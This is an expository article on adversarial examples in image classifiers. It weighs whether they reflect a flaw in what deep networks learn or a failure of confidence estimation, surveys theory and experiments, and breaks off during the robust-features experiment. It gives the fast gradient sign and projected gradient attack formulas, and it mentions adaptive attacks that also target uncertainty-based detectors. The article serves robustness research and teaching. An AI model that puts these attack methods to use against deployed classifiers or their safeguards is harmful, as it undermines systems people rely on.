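# Adversarial examples: a flaw in deep networks or a failure of confidence estimation?

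## Adversarial examples, confidence and the two readings

An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly and deliberately changed so that a machine-learning model mislabels it, although a person sees the same thing as before. The best-known case comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), in which an image-recognition network labels a photograph of a panda "panda" with 57.7% confidence. When a pattern far too faint for a person to notice is added to the photograph, the same network labels it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

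Researchers have studied such images in deep networks since 2013 and have explained them in two ways for nearly as long. On the flaw reading, the network has learned the wrong thing about pandas and gibbons, or computes its answers in a faulty way. On the confidence reading, the problem is that the network gave its wrong answer with 99.3% confidence. Any classifier will get some strange inputs wrong, but a sound one would report low confidence in those answers so that its user could disregard them. Engineers who accept the flaw reading try to change what networks learn, while those who accept the confidence reading work on uncertainty estimates.

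### How a network arrives at 99.3%

A classifier is a function that maps an input to one label from a fixed list. To a computer an image is a long row of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. The small photographs of CIFAR-10, a standard test collection with ten classes such as cat, truck and airplane, have 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 3,072 numbers. From these the last layer of the network computes one score $z_k$ per class, the logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to one:

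$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{z_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{z_j(x)}}$$

The network's label is the class with the largest $p_k$, and its confidence is that largest value. The odds for "panda" against all other classes together were about 1.4 to 1 before the change, and the odds for "gibbon" were about 142 to 1 after it. Because softmax exponentiates the logits, a lead of only about 5 over the combined score of the other classes is enough to produce odds of 142 to 1.

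The formula does not measure how much an input resembles the training images. The probabilities add up to one over the listed classes for any input, and confidence is low only when several logits are close together. Ordinary training raises the probability of the right class on the training images but does not directly constrain the logits for other inputs. Even good calibration, which means that confidence matches the share of correct answers on average, is a property of ordinary data and does not guarantee reliable confidence on a single altered image of a panda.

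### The discovery of 2013

People had beaten learned classifiers before. Serban, Poll and Visser (2020), in *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, trace the first publication to 2004, when researchers got spam past linear filters by editing the e-mails. The surprise in 2013 was how small the edit could be. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took an image $x$ and a wrong label $l$, and searched for the smallest change $r$ that makes the classifier $f$ output $l$:

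$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l, \quad x+r \in [0,1]^m$$

The second condition keeps all $m$ pixel values in their legal range. An exact solution is impractical to compute for a deep network, so they approximated one with a standard optimiser. This worked on every image they tried, for small networks that read handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, the photograph classifier AlexNet, and a network with about a billion parameters that had learned from YouTube images. The paper shows a random selection of the pictures altered to fool AlexNet, which classified them all as "ostrich".

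Random noise reduces accuracy far less than deliberate changes do. Szegedy and colleagues added so much noise to images of digits that the digits were hardly readable, and a network still classified 51% of them correctly. Deliberate changes about a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero.

The changes also carried over from one network to another. The team split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained networks on each. Changes computed against a network trained on the first half made a network trained on the second half misclassify 5.9% of the test digits, compared with 2.4% for random noise of about the same size. The effect was modest, but when the team scaled the changes up by roughly half, the error rates rose to 43% and 2.7%. Linear classifiers with no hidden layer had adversarial examples too.

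This paper can be used to support both readings. Szegedy and colleagues wrote of "intrinsic blind spots" in what networks learn, which fits the flaw reading. They also guessed that adversarial examples lie in pockets of extremely low probability that rarely appear in a test set. If that is right, the network has seen almost nothing like them, and under the confidence reading it should report low confidence there.

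### Attacks within a budget

Later work mostly turned the search around. Instead of asking for the smallest change that succeeds, researchers fix the largest change the attacker may make, the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$, and ask whether anything within it succeeds. As *SDM* (2026) states the definition, an adversarial example $x'$ for an input $x$ with true label $y$ satisfies

$$\arg\max_k f_k(x') \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad \|x'-x\|_p \le \varepsilon$$

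where $f_k$ is the network's output for class $k$. The subscript $p$ names the norm, the way of measuring size. With $p=0$ it counts the altered values, $p=2$ gives the ordinary Euclidean distance, and $p=\infty$ takes the largest change to any single value, however many values change. The last is the most common. According to *VanillaBench* (2026), the public leaderboard RobustBench uses a maximum change of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for the larger photographs of ImageNet. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the first of these lets the attacker move every value by eight steps.

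To find a change within the budget, the attacker borrows the machinery of training. Training lowers a loss $L(\theta,x,y)$, typically the negative logarithm of the probability of the true class, by adjusting the weights $\theta$. The attacker holds the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels so that the loss goes up. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* introduced the one-step version, the fast gradient sign method:

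$$x' = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

The gradient gives the direction in which a small change to each pixel value raises the loss. The sign function keeps only that direction, and each value then moves by the full $\varepsilon$. This takes one backward pass through the network. In the paper's tests, the attack caused an MNIST network to mislabel 89.4% of the test digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% on the mistakes. For a CIFAR-10 network, the figures were 87.15% and 96.6%. The paper attributes these errors to networks behaving almost linearly, so that thousands of tiny changes add up.

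A straight step of full length can overshoot. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, therefore relied on an iterated form, projected gradient descent:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y))\big)$$

Here $S$ is the set of allowed changes, $\alpha$ is a step size smaller than $\varepsilon$, and $\Pi$ moves any result outside the budget back to the nearest allowed point. Mądry and colleagues started this attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. The conjecture concerns the loss, and an attacker who must also get past something else, such as a detector, has to include it in the objective. An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge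 of the defence, including any uncertainty score.

### Training against the attack

The most successful defence so far is to train on the attacks themselves. Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner part is the attack, and the outer part adjusts the weights so that even the worst allowed change does little harm. In practice, the trainer perturbs images against the current network at every step, then trains the network on them with their original labels.

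Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network labels correctly under every change within the budget. Nobody can try every change, so evaluators run strong attacks (usually AutoAttack, a standard set of four) and count the inputs that survive. The published figure is therefore an upper bound, which a better attack can only lower. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) studied an ordinary CIFAR-10 network that labels 94.78% of unaltered test images correctly but has a robust accuracy of 0% at 8/255. Mądry and colleagues had reached 46% in 2017 with adversarial training.

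An earlier experiment shows that a network can learn to label adversarial examples more accurately and still be overconfident when it is wrong. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* reports that training an MNIST network on one-step attacks reduced its error on such attacks from 89.4% to 17.9%. Its average confidence on the remaining mistakes was still 81.4%.

### Which mistakes count

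Goodfellow, who coined the term "adversarial example", noted in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) that the field had no standard definition of it. He preferred to define it broadly, as an input that an attacker has designed to cause a mistake, even if the change is large or the attack fails. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) lists three common formulas, which require the new label to differ from the old prediction, from the true label of the original input, or from the true label of the changed input. The three agree when the network classified the original input correctly and the change is too small to alter what a person sees.

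Definitions also differ in whether the mistake must be confident, which matters much more here. The definition with a budget above counts any wrong label. Gal and Smith (2018), in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, count only confident mistakes. In their definition, the model must assign the original and changed inputs to different classes, both with high probability. For a classifier with two classes, they suggest 0.9 as the threshold. They set no budget, and they include fooling images, which look like nothing to a person but still receive a confident label.

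Suppose a network that tells cats from dogs gives a photograph of a cat a 0.97 probability of being a cat. An attacker changes the photograph within the budget and lowers that probability to 0.40, so the network now labels it "dog" with confidence 0.60. The changed photograph is an adversarial example under the any-wrong-label definition but not under Gal and Smith's, because 0.60 is below the 0.9 threshold. A user who ignores answers below that threshold is not harmed. But the attacker may keep searching, and if another change within the same budget lowers the cat's probability to 0.05, that photograph is adversarial under both definitions.

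The two definitions call for different attacks. An attacker who wants the smallest possible change stops just across the border between two classes, where the top two probabilities are nearly equal and confidence cannot be much above one half. An exact solution to the problem Szegedy and colleagues posed would lie there, and a confidence threshold would catch it, though their approximate solutions may have gone further. *Wild Patterns* (2017) therefore recommends smallest-change examples for studying how sensitive a model is, and maximum-confidence examples for testing its security.

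Raising the ordinary loss is not quite the right objective either. With ten classes, an attacker can push the true class down to 1% and leave 11% on each of the other nine, which gives a high loss and a hopelessly unsure network. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, instead maximise the probability of whichever wrong class is easiest to raise:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \max_{k \neq y} \; f_k(x+\delta)$$

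An evaluation that skips this step can make a network with a reject option look safer than it is.

The confidence threshold must be chosen with the same care. Salvatore and colleagues note that ordinary networks often have a confidence of 95% or more, while adversarially trained ones reach only 60% to 70% on CIFAR-10 test images they get right. A threshold of 0.9 would leave such a network with few confident mistakes, but also few confident answers of any kind. Stutz and colleagues avoid this by setting the threshold separately for each network, so that it rejects at most 1% of the unaltered images the network labels correctly. They then measure error only on inputs that an attacker can get past the threshold. At a threshold of zero, every input passes and the measure becomes the ordinary robust error, or one minus robust accuracy.

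### The two theses

The weak form of the flaw reading holds that ordinary training produces networks that mislabel images very close to ordinary ones, and that this is a fault in the function they compute, regardless of the confidence they report. Mądry and colleagues took roughly this view when they wrote that current models "are not learning the underlying concepts in a robust manner". The view is hard to deny when a network's robust accuracy is 0%.

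The strong form adds that the wrong labels follow from what the network has learned about the classes, and that nobody will get rid of adversarial examples, including the confident ones, without changing that. Salvatore and colleagues defend a version of this claim. They argue that networks confidently assign to each class a vastly larger part of image space than people would, and that robustness requires aligning the two. Because their argument is about confident answers, it directly addresses the rival reading that adversarial examples are a failure of confidence estimation.

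The weak confidence reading is the practical claim that much of the damage comes from the network's confidence, and that a network with better uncertainty estimates would reject many of the inputs that now fool it, even if it could not label them correctly. Rejecting an input is called abstention, and Stutz and colleagues built their training method on this idea.

In the strong form, a model with sound uncertainty would have no adversarial examples in Gal and Smith's sense. It would be right on inputs close to what it has learned and unsure on all others. This uncertainty is epistemic, meaning that it comes from having seen too little data like the present input. Aleatoric uncertainty, by contrast, remains because the input itself is ambiguous. Gal and Smith proved this for an idealised Bayesian neural network, which averages the predictions of many networks that all fit the training data.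 They acknowledge that the proof does not show that such a model exists.

The weak forms of the two readings are compatible, since a network can mistake a panda for a gibbon and also be too confident in that answer. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* argues that networks fail to learn the true concepts and that they are "overly confident at points that do not occur in the data distribution". The strong forms conflict over whether anyone can fix the confidence without changing the rest of the network.

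The disagreement is partly about definitions. If a network abstains on the altered panda, the attack has failed by Gal and Smith's definition. The abstention still counts as an error under the any-wrong-label definition and in robust accuracy, because a person sees a panda and the network did not output that label. Someone who holds the strong confidence reading has to treat this outcome as acceptable. They also have the harder task of explaining why an image that looks ordinary to people should count as unfamiliar to a good model.

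### What each thesis predicts

The strong forms lead to different expectations on four points.

| | If the flaw reading is right | If the confidence reading is right |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty scores under adaptive attack | An attacker who targets the label and the score together finds inputs that are wrong and look certain, because the score rests on the same learned features. | A sound score stays high on wrong answers even when the attacker knows it. Scores that fail are poor approximations. |
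| Abstention | It stops careless attacks. Against adaptive ones, it works only by turning away many good inputs too. | It removes nearly all confident mistakes and costs few ordinary inputs. |
| Content of the perturbations | They contain patterns that the network has learned to treat as evidence for the wrong class. | They need no content. They move the input to where the model has no data, and the label there is arbitrary. |
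| Models other than deep networks | Models that learn the same things from the same data share the weakness. If the fault lies in how deep networks compute, simpler models escape it. | Depth is beside the point. Models that stay confident away from their data fail, and models that lose confidence there do not. |

The last entry for the flaw reading has two parts because the fault could lie in what networks learn or in how they compute. The linear classifiers of 2013 already count against any version of the second explanation that blames depth alone. The same distinction applies, less visibly, to the third row. If the fault lay purely in the computation, the perturbations might be meaningless patterns that the layers happen to amplify.

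Each side can also explain away a failed prediction. In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) broke Bayesian networks with fairly unsophisticated attacks, and the networks' uncertainty scores also failed to flag the altered inputs. A defender of the strong confidence reading can answer that those networks only approximate the ideal in the theorem. This is true, but the same reply is available after every failure, and each use of it makes the thesis less applicable to networks that people can build. When a detector or a reject option holds up, supporters of the flaw reading can reply that nobody has attacked it hard enough yet. They have sometimes been right, since measured robustness is only an upper bound. The third row is the least open to either reply, because researchers can test directly whether perturbations contain patterns that are real evidence for a class, and the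 answer depends neither on how ideal an uncertainty estimate is nor on how hard anyone has attacked it.

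## Whether the fault is peculiar to deep networks

When adversarial examples reached a wider audience in 2014, many writers treated them as a defect of deep learning. Ran Bi's KDnuggets article *Does Deep Learning Have Deep Flaws?* (2014) reported that researchers had found the flaw in "almost every deep neural network", and raised the question of whether the human brain had it too. If the flaw is confined to deep networks, the simple explanation is that something goes wrong in the way they compute, and other kinds of model should be safe.

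Zachary Lipton replied on the same site in *(Deep Learning's Deep Flaws)'s Deep Flaws* (2015) that nearly all learning algorithms are vulnerable. One of his examples was logistic regression, a linear classifier that turns a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability. If it has thousands of inputs, an attacker can fool it by pushing one to an extreme value, and a person who looks at only a few inputs at a time may not notice. In a decision tree, which sorts inputs through a series of yes-or-no questions, changing one answer can be enough. These are large changes to a single value, though, and Lipton conceded that pixels are different because their values are limited. His examples show that other models can be fooled, but not that a faint change spread over a whole image can fool them.

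At the request of the site's editor, Ian Goodfellow wrote *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* (2015), in which he called it a myth that deep learning is more vulnerable than other methods. He and his colleagues had produced adversarial examples for every model they had tested, including nearest neighbour, which copies the label of the most similar training image. The most resistant technique they had studied, adversarial training, was a deep learning technique. Lipton had been somewhat reassured that an attacker needs access to the model, but Goodfellow answered that an attacker can train a substitute and rely on the same changes to fool the original. He also argued, in answer to Bi's question about the brain, that people do not make the same mistakes as the models, since the altered images are not optical illusions for us.

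Goodfellow thought that adversarial examples arise because deep networks are too linear. The list of myths also included the opposite explanation, that they come from the networks' extreme non-linearity.

### Why many tiny changes add up

The argument for this, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, starts with a model that has no depth at all. A linear classifier multiplies each of its $n$ inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker adds a perturbation $\eta$ to the input $x$, the output becomes

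$$w^\top(x+\eta) = w^\top x + w^\top \eta$$

Suppose that no input may change by more than $\varepsilon$. The attacker gets the largest increase by raising every input that has a positive weight and lowering every input that has a negative one, each by the full $\varepsilon$. Each input then contributes $\varepsilon$ times the size of its weight, so with an average weight size of $m$ the output shifts by

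$$w^\top \eta = \varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i| = \varepsilon m n$$

The budget limits each input separately and does not shrink as inputs are added, while the shift grows in proportion to their number. Noise with random signs does far less, because its contributions mostly cancel. If all the weights have size $m$, the typical shift from noise is only $\varepsilon m \sqrt{n}$. Here are both shifts for a budget of 8/255 and an average weight of 0.01:

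| Image | Inputs | Shift aligned with the weights | Typical shift from random signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 pixels | 3,072 | 0.96 | 0.02 |
| Photograph, 224 × 224 pixels | 150,528 | 47 | 0.12 |

In logistic regression the output is the logarithm of the odds, so a shift of 0.96 multiplies the odds by about 2.6, and a shift of 47 multiplies them by more than $10^{20}$. An attacker who knows the weights can shift the output $\sqrt{n}$ times as far as noise does, which is 55 times for the small image and 388 times for the large one. This would explain the 2013 finding that networks tolerate heavy noise but fail under much smaller deliberate changes. It would also explain why training on noise is a poor defence. When Goodfellow and his co-authors trained an MNIST network with two forms of noise, the one-step attack still caused error rates of 86.2% and 90.4%, compared with 89.4%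 without noise training.

Even a logistic regression with ten weights shows the effect. In *Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet* (2015), Andrej Karpathy sets each weight to 1 or −1 and starts with an input whose score is −3, which gives class 1 a probability of 5%. Changing each of the input's ten values by 0.5 in the direction of its weight's sign adds 5 to the score and raises the probability to 88%.

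Designers build deep networks largely from linear parts because such networks are easier to train, though the networks as a whole are not linear functions. The most common non-linear part, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Goodfellow and his co-authors moved an image of a handwritten 4 step by step along the attack direction and plotted a network's ten logits. The plotted lines were made up of conspicuously straight segments.

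They also attacked shallow models directly. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, the one-step attack gave a softmax classifier without hidden layers an error rate of 99.9%, with an average confidence of 79.3% in its mistakes. A deep maxout network was wrong a little less often, at 89.4%, but was much more confident in its mistakes, at 97.6%. For a logistic regression that only had to tell 3s from 7s, the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%.

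A budget of 0.25 is eight times the usual 8/255, and the changes are visible, although people can still read the digits. Karpathy therefore trained a linear classifier on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs, shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels. He made it label photographs as goldfish and other classes by adding a fraction of the class's weights to them, and the changes could be very faint. But his best version labelled only 3% of ordinary photographs correctly, out of 1,000 classes, so it is less surprising that it can be fooled than that an accurate classifier can.

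### Linear classifiers that resist

Tanay and Griffin (2016) raised the main objection in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. They accepted that the shift $\varepsilon m n$ grows with the number of inputs, but pointed out that the original output $w^\top x$ grows too. If both grow at the same rate, a larger image is no easier to attack.

To test this, Tanay and Griffin enlarged the MNIST digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, which multiplies the number of inputs by 51, and trained a linear classifier to tell 3s from 7s at each size. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. Fooling them on 99% of the digits required changes with a Euclidean size of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones, or a typical change of about 0.16 per pixel in both cases.

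They also constructed a problem on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. In each 100 × 100 pixel image, the left half is random noise and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier trained on 5,000 images of each class gives the left half weights near zero and the right half equal weights. To move a black-sided image to the border between the classes, an attacker has to raise the right half to mid-grey. That is an average change of 0.5 per pixel in that half, about sixteen times a budget of 8/255. Raising it further turns it white, and a person would then change the label too. The classifier is linear and has 10,000 inputs, so linearity and high dimension together are not sufficient to produce adversarial examples.

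The two sides disagree about how fast $w^\top x$ grows. When the weights follow a pattern in the images, as they do with the black and white halves, the output grows in proportion to $n$ and the attacker gains nothing from a larger image. When the weights have little to do with the image, the contributions to $w^\top x$ mostly cancel, as they do for noise, so the output grows only like $\sqrt{n}$ and the attacker's shift overtakes it. Enlarging a digit by interpolation adds pixels without adding much detail, so the MNIST test was bound to favour Tanay and Griffin.

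Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, shrank detailed images to four sizes between 64 × 64 and 400 × 400 pixels and trained 192 networks, each at a single size. They then measured the distortion needed to fool each network on 90% of the images it had labelled correctly. The networks generally became easier to fool as the images grew. For an adversarially trained network that sorts photographs of vegetable seeds, the typical change per colour value needed to fool it fell from about 4 steps out of 255 at the smallest size to 1.7 at the largest. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the data, which theorems on the concentration of measure address, or the architecture of the networks.

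Tanay and Griffin attributed adversarial examples to the tilt of a classifier's border. Natural images vary a great deal in some directions of image space and hardly at all in others. If a classifier tilts its border along a direction in which the data barely vary, its labels for ordinary images stay almost the same, but the border can then run very close to every image. In one of their calculations, the variance of the data in one direction is a millionth of the variance in the other, and tilting the border from 10% to 90% of a right angle changes the labels of only 0.2% of the data. *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations* (2018) reports deliberately tilting the borders of MNIST classifiers. As the tilt increased, the classifiers performed equally well on normal digits but became more and more vulnerable.

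Whether the border tilts in practice depends on training. Tanay and Griffin replaced 5% of the images in their black-and-white problem with pure noise. With regularisation, a penalty that discourages a model from fitting every training image, the border hardly moved and the classifier stayed hard to fool. Without it, the classifier fitted the noise images perfectly, its border turned by 97% of a right angle, and barely visible changes fooled it. These changes looked like the faint, meaningless patterns that fool deep networks. Preprocessing can have an even stronger effect. After a standard step that rescales all directions of variation to the same size, a regularised linear classifier misclassified only 1.5% of MNIST 3s and 7s, yet changes of around $10^{-18}$ were enough to switch its labels.

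Karpathy saw a milder version of this on ImageNet. His heavily regularised linear classifiers were harder to fool but less accurate, while one with very little regularisation gave wrong labels with 100% confidence to images that looked unchanged.

Tanay and Griffin suspected that deep networks suffer from a non-linear form of tilting, caused by overfitting, and they admitted that nobody knew how to regularise such networks effectively. This suspicion has held up less well than the objection. Goodfellow had already tried weight decay, adding noise and averaging over several models, without success. The tilting explanation also implies that adversarial examples lie outside the thin region of image space that contains natural images, but Salvatore and colleagues note that researchers have since found some inside it.

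Evidence from deep networks also counts against the linear explanation. Networks built from ReLUs are exactly linear within small regions of image space and bend at the borders between them. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its one-step adversarial example lie in different regions, and that a network bends more often along the attack direction than along random ones. It concludes that this falsifies the linear explanation. The finding does rule out the exact version, but the conclusion seems too strong to me for the approximate version, since a line with many slight bends can still be nearly straight.

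### Resistant networks that training does not find

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* argues that deep networks, unlike linear models, can represent functions that resist attack. A linear model cannot hold its output constant around each training image and also give different images different outputs. By the universal approximation theorem, a network with one hidden layer and enough units can approximate any reasonable function as closely as desired, including one that does both. The theorem does not guarantee that training will find such a function, and ordinary training does not optimize for resistance to attack. On this argument, the fault lies in how people train deep networks, and depth is part of the remedy.

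Later theorems described precisely, at least for small networks, the gap between what a network can represent and what training finds. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, studied ReLU networks with one hidden layer that sort images into two classes. They scaled every training image to length $\sqrt{n}$ and assumed that the images are nearly at right angles to one another. They first constructed a resistant network by hand, with one hidden unit per training image that responds only near that image. An attacker needs a change of order $\sqrt{n}$ to switch a label, and no network can raise that order because the images themselves are only about that far apart.

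They then proved that if gradient descent with very small steps fits the training images, it instead approaches a network in which a single pattern, added to one class and subtracted from the other, switches the label of every training image. With $N$ training images, the pattern has a size of order $\sqrt{n/N}$. When there are about as many images as inputs, its size stays constant as $n$ increases, while $\sqrt{n}$ keeps growing. The width of the network and its starting weights make no difference. The proof covers only fairly small training sets, though in experiments the same pattern also switched almost all labels in much larger ones.

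A network with one unit per training image has merely memorised its data, so it may not be a fair comparison. Frei and colleagues (2023) partly answered this objection in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*. They proved that, for data in well-separated clusters, the trained network classifies new data well but is still easy to attack, even though there are networks that classify the data correctly and resist attack.

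The same training procedure may produce a fragile network or a resistant one depending on the type of hidden unit. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, took similar data, with $K$ clusters divided between two classes, and changed the hidden units. Ordinary ReLU units tend to learn the average direction of each class, and a change of about $1/\sqrt{K}$, or 0.1 with 100 clusters, can then make the network misclassify an input. Units that respond less to inputs at an angle to their weights tend to learn each cluster separately, and the network withstands changes of up to about 0.71, half the distance between two cluster centres. Min and Vidal proved these figures for classifiers written down by hand. Applying them to trained networks depends on the conjecture that training arrives at those classifiers, which their experiments support.

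### Convolutional networks before any training

Another group of theorems removes training altogether and asks whether networks with random weights have adversarial examples. Most of this work concerned fully connected networks, in which every unit receives every output of the previous layer. Image classifiers are more often convolutional, which means that they apply the same small set of weights at every position of the image. Daniely had shown in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) that random convolutional networks have adversarial examples too, but not at the smallest possible distance, and without a method of finding them. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, supplied both under somewhat stricter assumptions:

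- Every weight is an independent draw from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero. In the convolutional layers its variance is one divided by the number of channels (values per position) entering the layer, and in the final layer it is one divided by the number of inputs to that layer. This is the standard Xavier initialisation, a common starting point for training.
- The number of layers stays fixed as the image grows, and the number of channels does not increase too much from one layer to the next.
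- Every layer, including the input, has at least a constant times $\log P$ channels and at most $P$, where $P$ is the number of positions and is itself large.
- The activation function is smooth, with bounded first and second derivatives, is zero at zero, and never has a slope near zero at both $r$ and $-r$. This excludes ReLU but admits smooth versions of it.
- The network has two classes, and the sign of its single output is the label.

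For any fixed input with values between −1 and 1, one step of gradient descent switches the label with probability at least 0.95 over the random draw of the weights. The length of that step does not grow with the size of the image. If most input values are well away from zero, the step is of order $\|x\|/\sqrt{n}$, where $\|x\|$ is the length of the input and $n$ is the number of values in it. Ignoring a constant that depends on the depth and the activation function, that is 1.8% of the input's length for 3,072 values and 0.26% for 150,528.

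The proof is similar to the linear explanation. With high probability, the output at $x$ is no larger than some constant $a$, and the gradient there is at least some constant $C$. The gradient also changes by at most $C/3$ within a distance of $2a/C$, so the network is nearly linear in that neighbourhood. Following the gradient for that distance changes the output by at least $\frac{2a}{C} \cdot \frac{2C}{3} = \frac{4a}{3}$, which is more than $a$, so the sign flips. Tanay and Griffin's objection does not apply here, because the random weights are independent of the image and the original output stays small.

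The theorem shows that convolution and depth do not by themselves protect a network. A network can be vulnerable before it is trained, so training need not introduce the weakness. But the theorem does not show that convolution or depth causes it, since a random linear function is just as vulnerable. Daniely and Mehalel use such a function to show that the distance in their theorem is essentially the smallest possible.

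The "most" in their title refers to random draws of weights, not to trained weights. Vardi and colleagues had already warned that what holds for random networks may fail for trained ones, and adversarial training does produce weights that resist attack better. The assumptions also differ from practice, since a colour photograph has three channels and the constants in the proof require thousands at the very least. The theorem covers only the sign of the output, so a step that moves the output just past zero satisfies it without making the network confident in the new label.

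### Which versions of the charge survive

Models other than deep networks also have adversarial examples, so depth is not needed to produce them. But a linear model does not necessarily have them, however many inputs it has. Tanay and Griffin's black and white images provide a counterexample.

There is much stronger support for a narrower criticism, that ordinary training tends to produce fragile networks even where the same architecture could represent resistant ones. The proofs cover only shallow networks on idealised data, but the success of adversarial training on larger networks suggests that the same is true of them. This is a fault in deep learning as people practise it, and Min and Vidal's result suggests that it comes from the choice of architecture as well as the training procedure.

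Deep networks may also have the fault to a greater degree. They fail on detailed photographs under changes nobody can see, and on MNIST they were more confident in their mistakes than the shallow classifier was. A fair comparison on photographs would need a linear classifier that recognises them well, and there may not be one, since Karpathy's was only 3% accurate.

All this counts against the version of the flaw reading that blames the way deep networks compute. It does not decide between the version that blames what networks learn and the confidence reading, since both allow a linear classifier to fail. (The confidence reading's favourite exception is the radial-basis network, whose confidence falls as an input moves away from the training data.)

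A 2014 result favours the view that different models have learned something in common. Goodfellow and his co-authors made adversarial examples against a deep maxout network and gave them to a shallow softmax classifier. When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time, compared with 11% if they had picked at random among the nine wrong digits. Two such different models should not agree so often if the labels of perturbed images were arbitrary.

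## Whether the wrong answer follows from what the network has learned

When a deep network and a shallow one make the same mistake far more often than expected by chance, they have probably learned something in common. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposes that both have learned faint patterns in photographs that predict the label but that people cannot see. A network trained only for accuracy uses these patterns as readily as it uses ears and tails. On this account, an attacker who adds the faint pattern of a gibbon to a photograph of a panda gives the network genuine evidence for "gibbon".

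This is the strongest version of the flaw reading because it explains the network's confidence as well as its label. If nearly all the training images with the pattern showed gibbons, 99.3% is roughly the confidence those images justify.

### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define their terms for two classes, with a label $y$ that is either 1 or −1. A feature is any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled so that it has mean zero and variance one over the data. The furriness of an image could be a feature, and so could the brightness of one pixel. A feature is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho > 0$, if it correlates with the label:

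$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[y \cdot f(x)\big] \ge \rho$$

It is $\gamma$-robustly useful, for some $\gamma > 0$, if the correlation survives the worst change $\delta$ that an attacker may make to each image:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma$$

Here $\Delta(x)$ is the set of allowed changes. A useful, non-robust feature clearly meets the first condition but fails the second even for $\gamma = 0$, so an attacker can make it indicate the wrong class. Interviewed for the Communications of the ACM article *Malevolent Machine Learning*, Ilyas gave a dog's floppy ear as an example of a robust feature, since it still indicates a dog after small changes to its pixels.

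A pattern can be both invisible to people and highly predictive. In an invented example, each image has 3,072 values, and each value has a fixed plus or minus sign, chosen at random. In class 1, the values with a plus are 0.02 brighter than average and those with a minus are 0.02 darker. In class −1 it is the other way round. Every value also has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, which hides the pattern from a person. But a classifier that flips the values with a minus and adds everything up gets about 61 above average for class 1 and 61 below for class −1, with noise of only about 5.5. It is right practically every time, and the scaled feature has a correlation of 0.996 with the label. An attacker who can change each value by up to 8/255 can shift the sum by 96, which changes the correlation to −0.57.

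Ordinary training does not discourage the use of such a feature. In this framework, a classifier outputs the sign of a weighted sum of features, and training rewards any weight that raises the correlation between the sum and the label. Adversarial training, by contrast, penalises features that the attacker can reverse.

### Training on labels that look wrong

Whether real photographs contain such features is an empirical question. Ilyas and colleagues tested it by building a training set in which, to a person, the labels look wrong:

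1. They trained an ordinary ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, on the unaltered training images.
2. They picked a target class $t$ for each training image. In one version they drew it at random. In the other they always took the next class on the list, so that cats became deer and dogs became frogs.
3. They perturbed the image with 100 steps of projected gradient descent so that the network classified it as $t$. The Euclidean size of the change was at most 0.5 for CIFAR-10, which is about 2 steps out of 255 per colour value if the change is spread evenly.
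4. They stored the perturbed image with the label $t$ and discarded the true label.
5. They trained a new network from scratch on these images alone and tested it on ordinary, unperturbed test images with their true labels.

They also did this for Restricted ImageNet, which sorts some of the ImageNet photographs into nine broad groups such as dogs, birds and insects. The budget there was 3.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
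|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images, true labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, next class as label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

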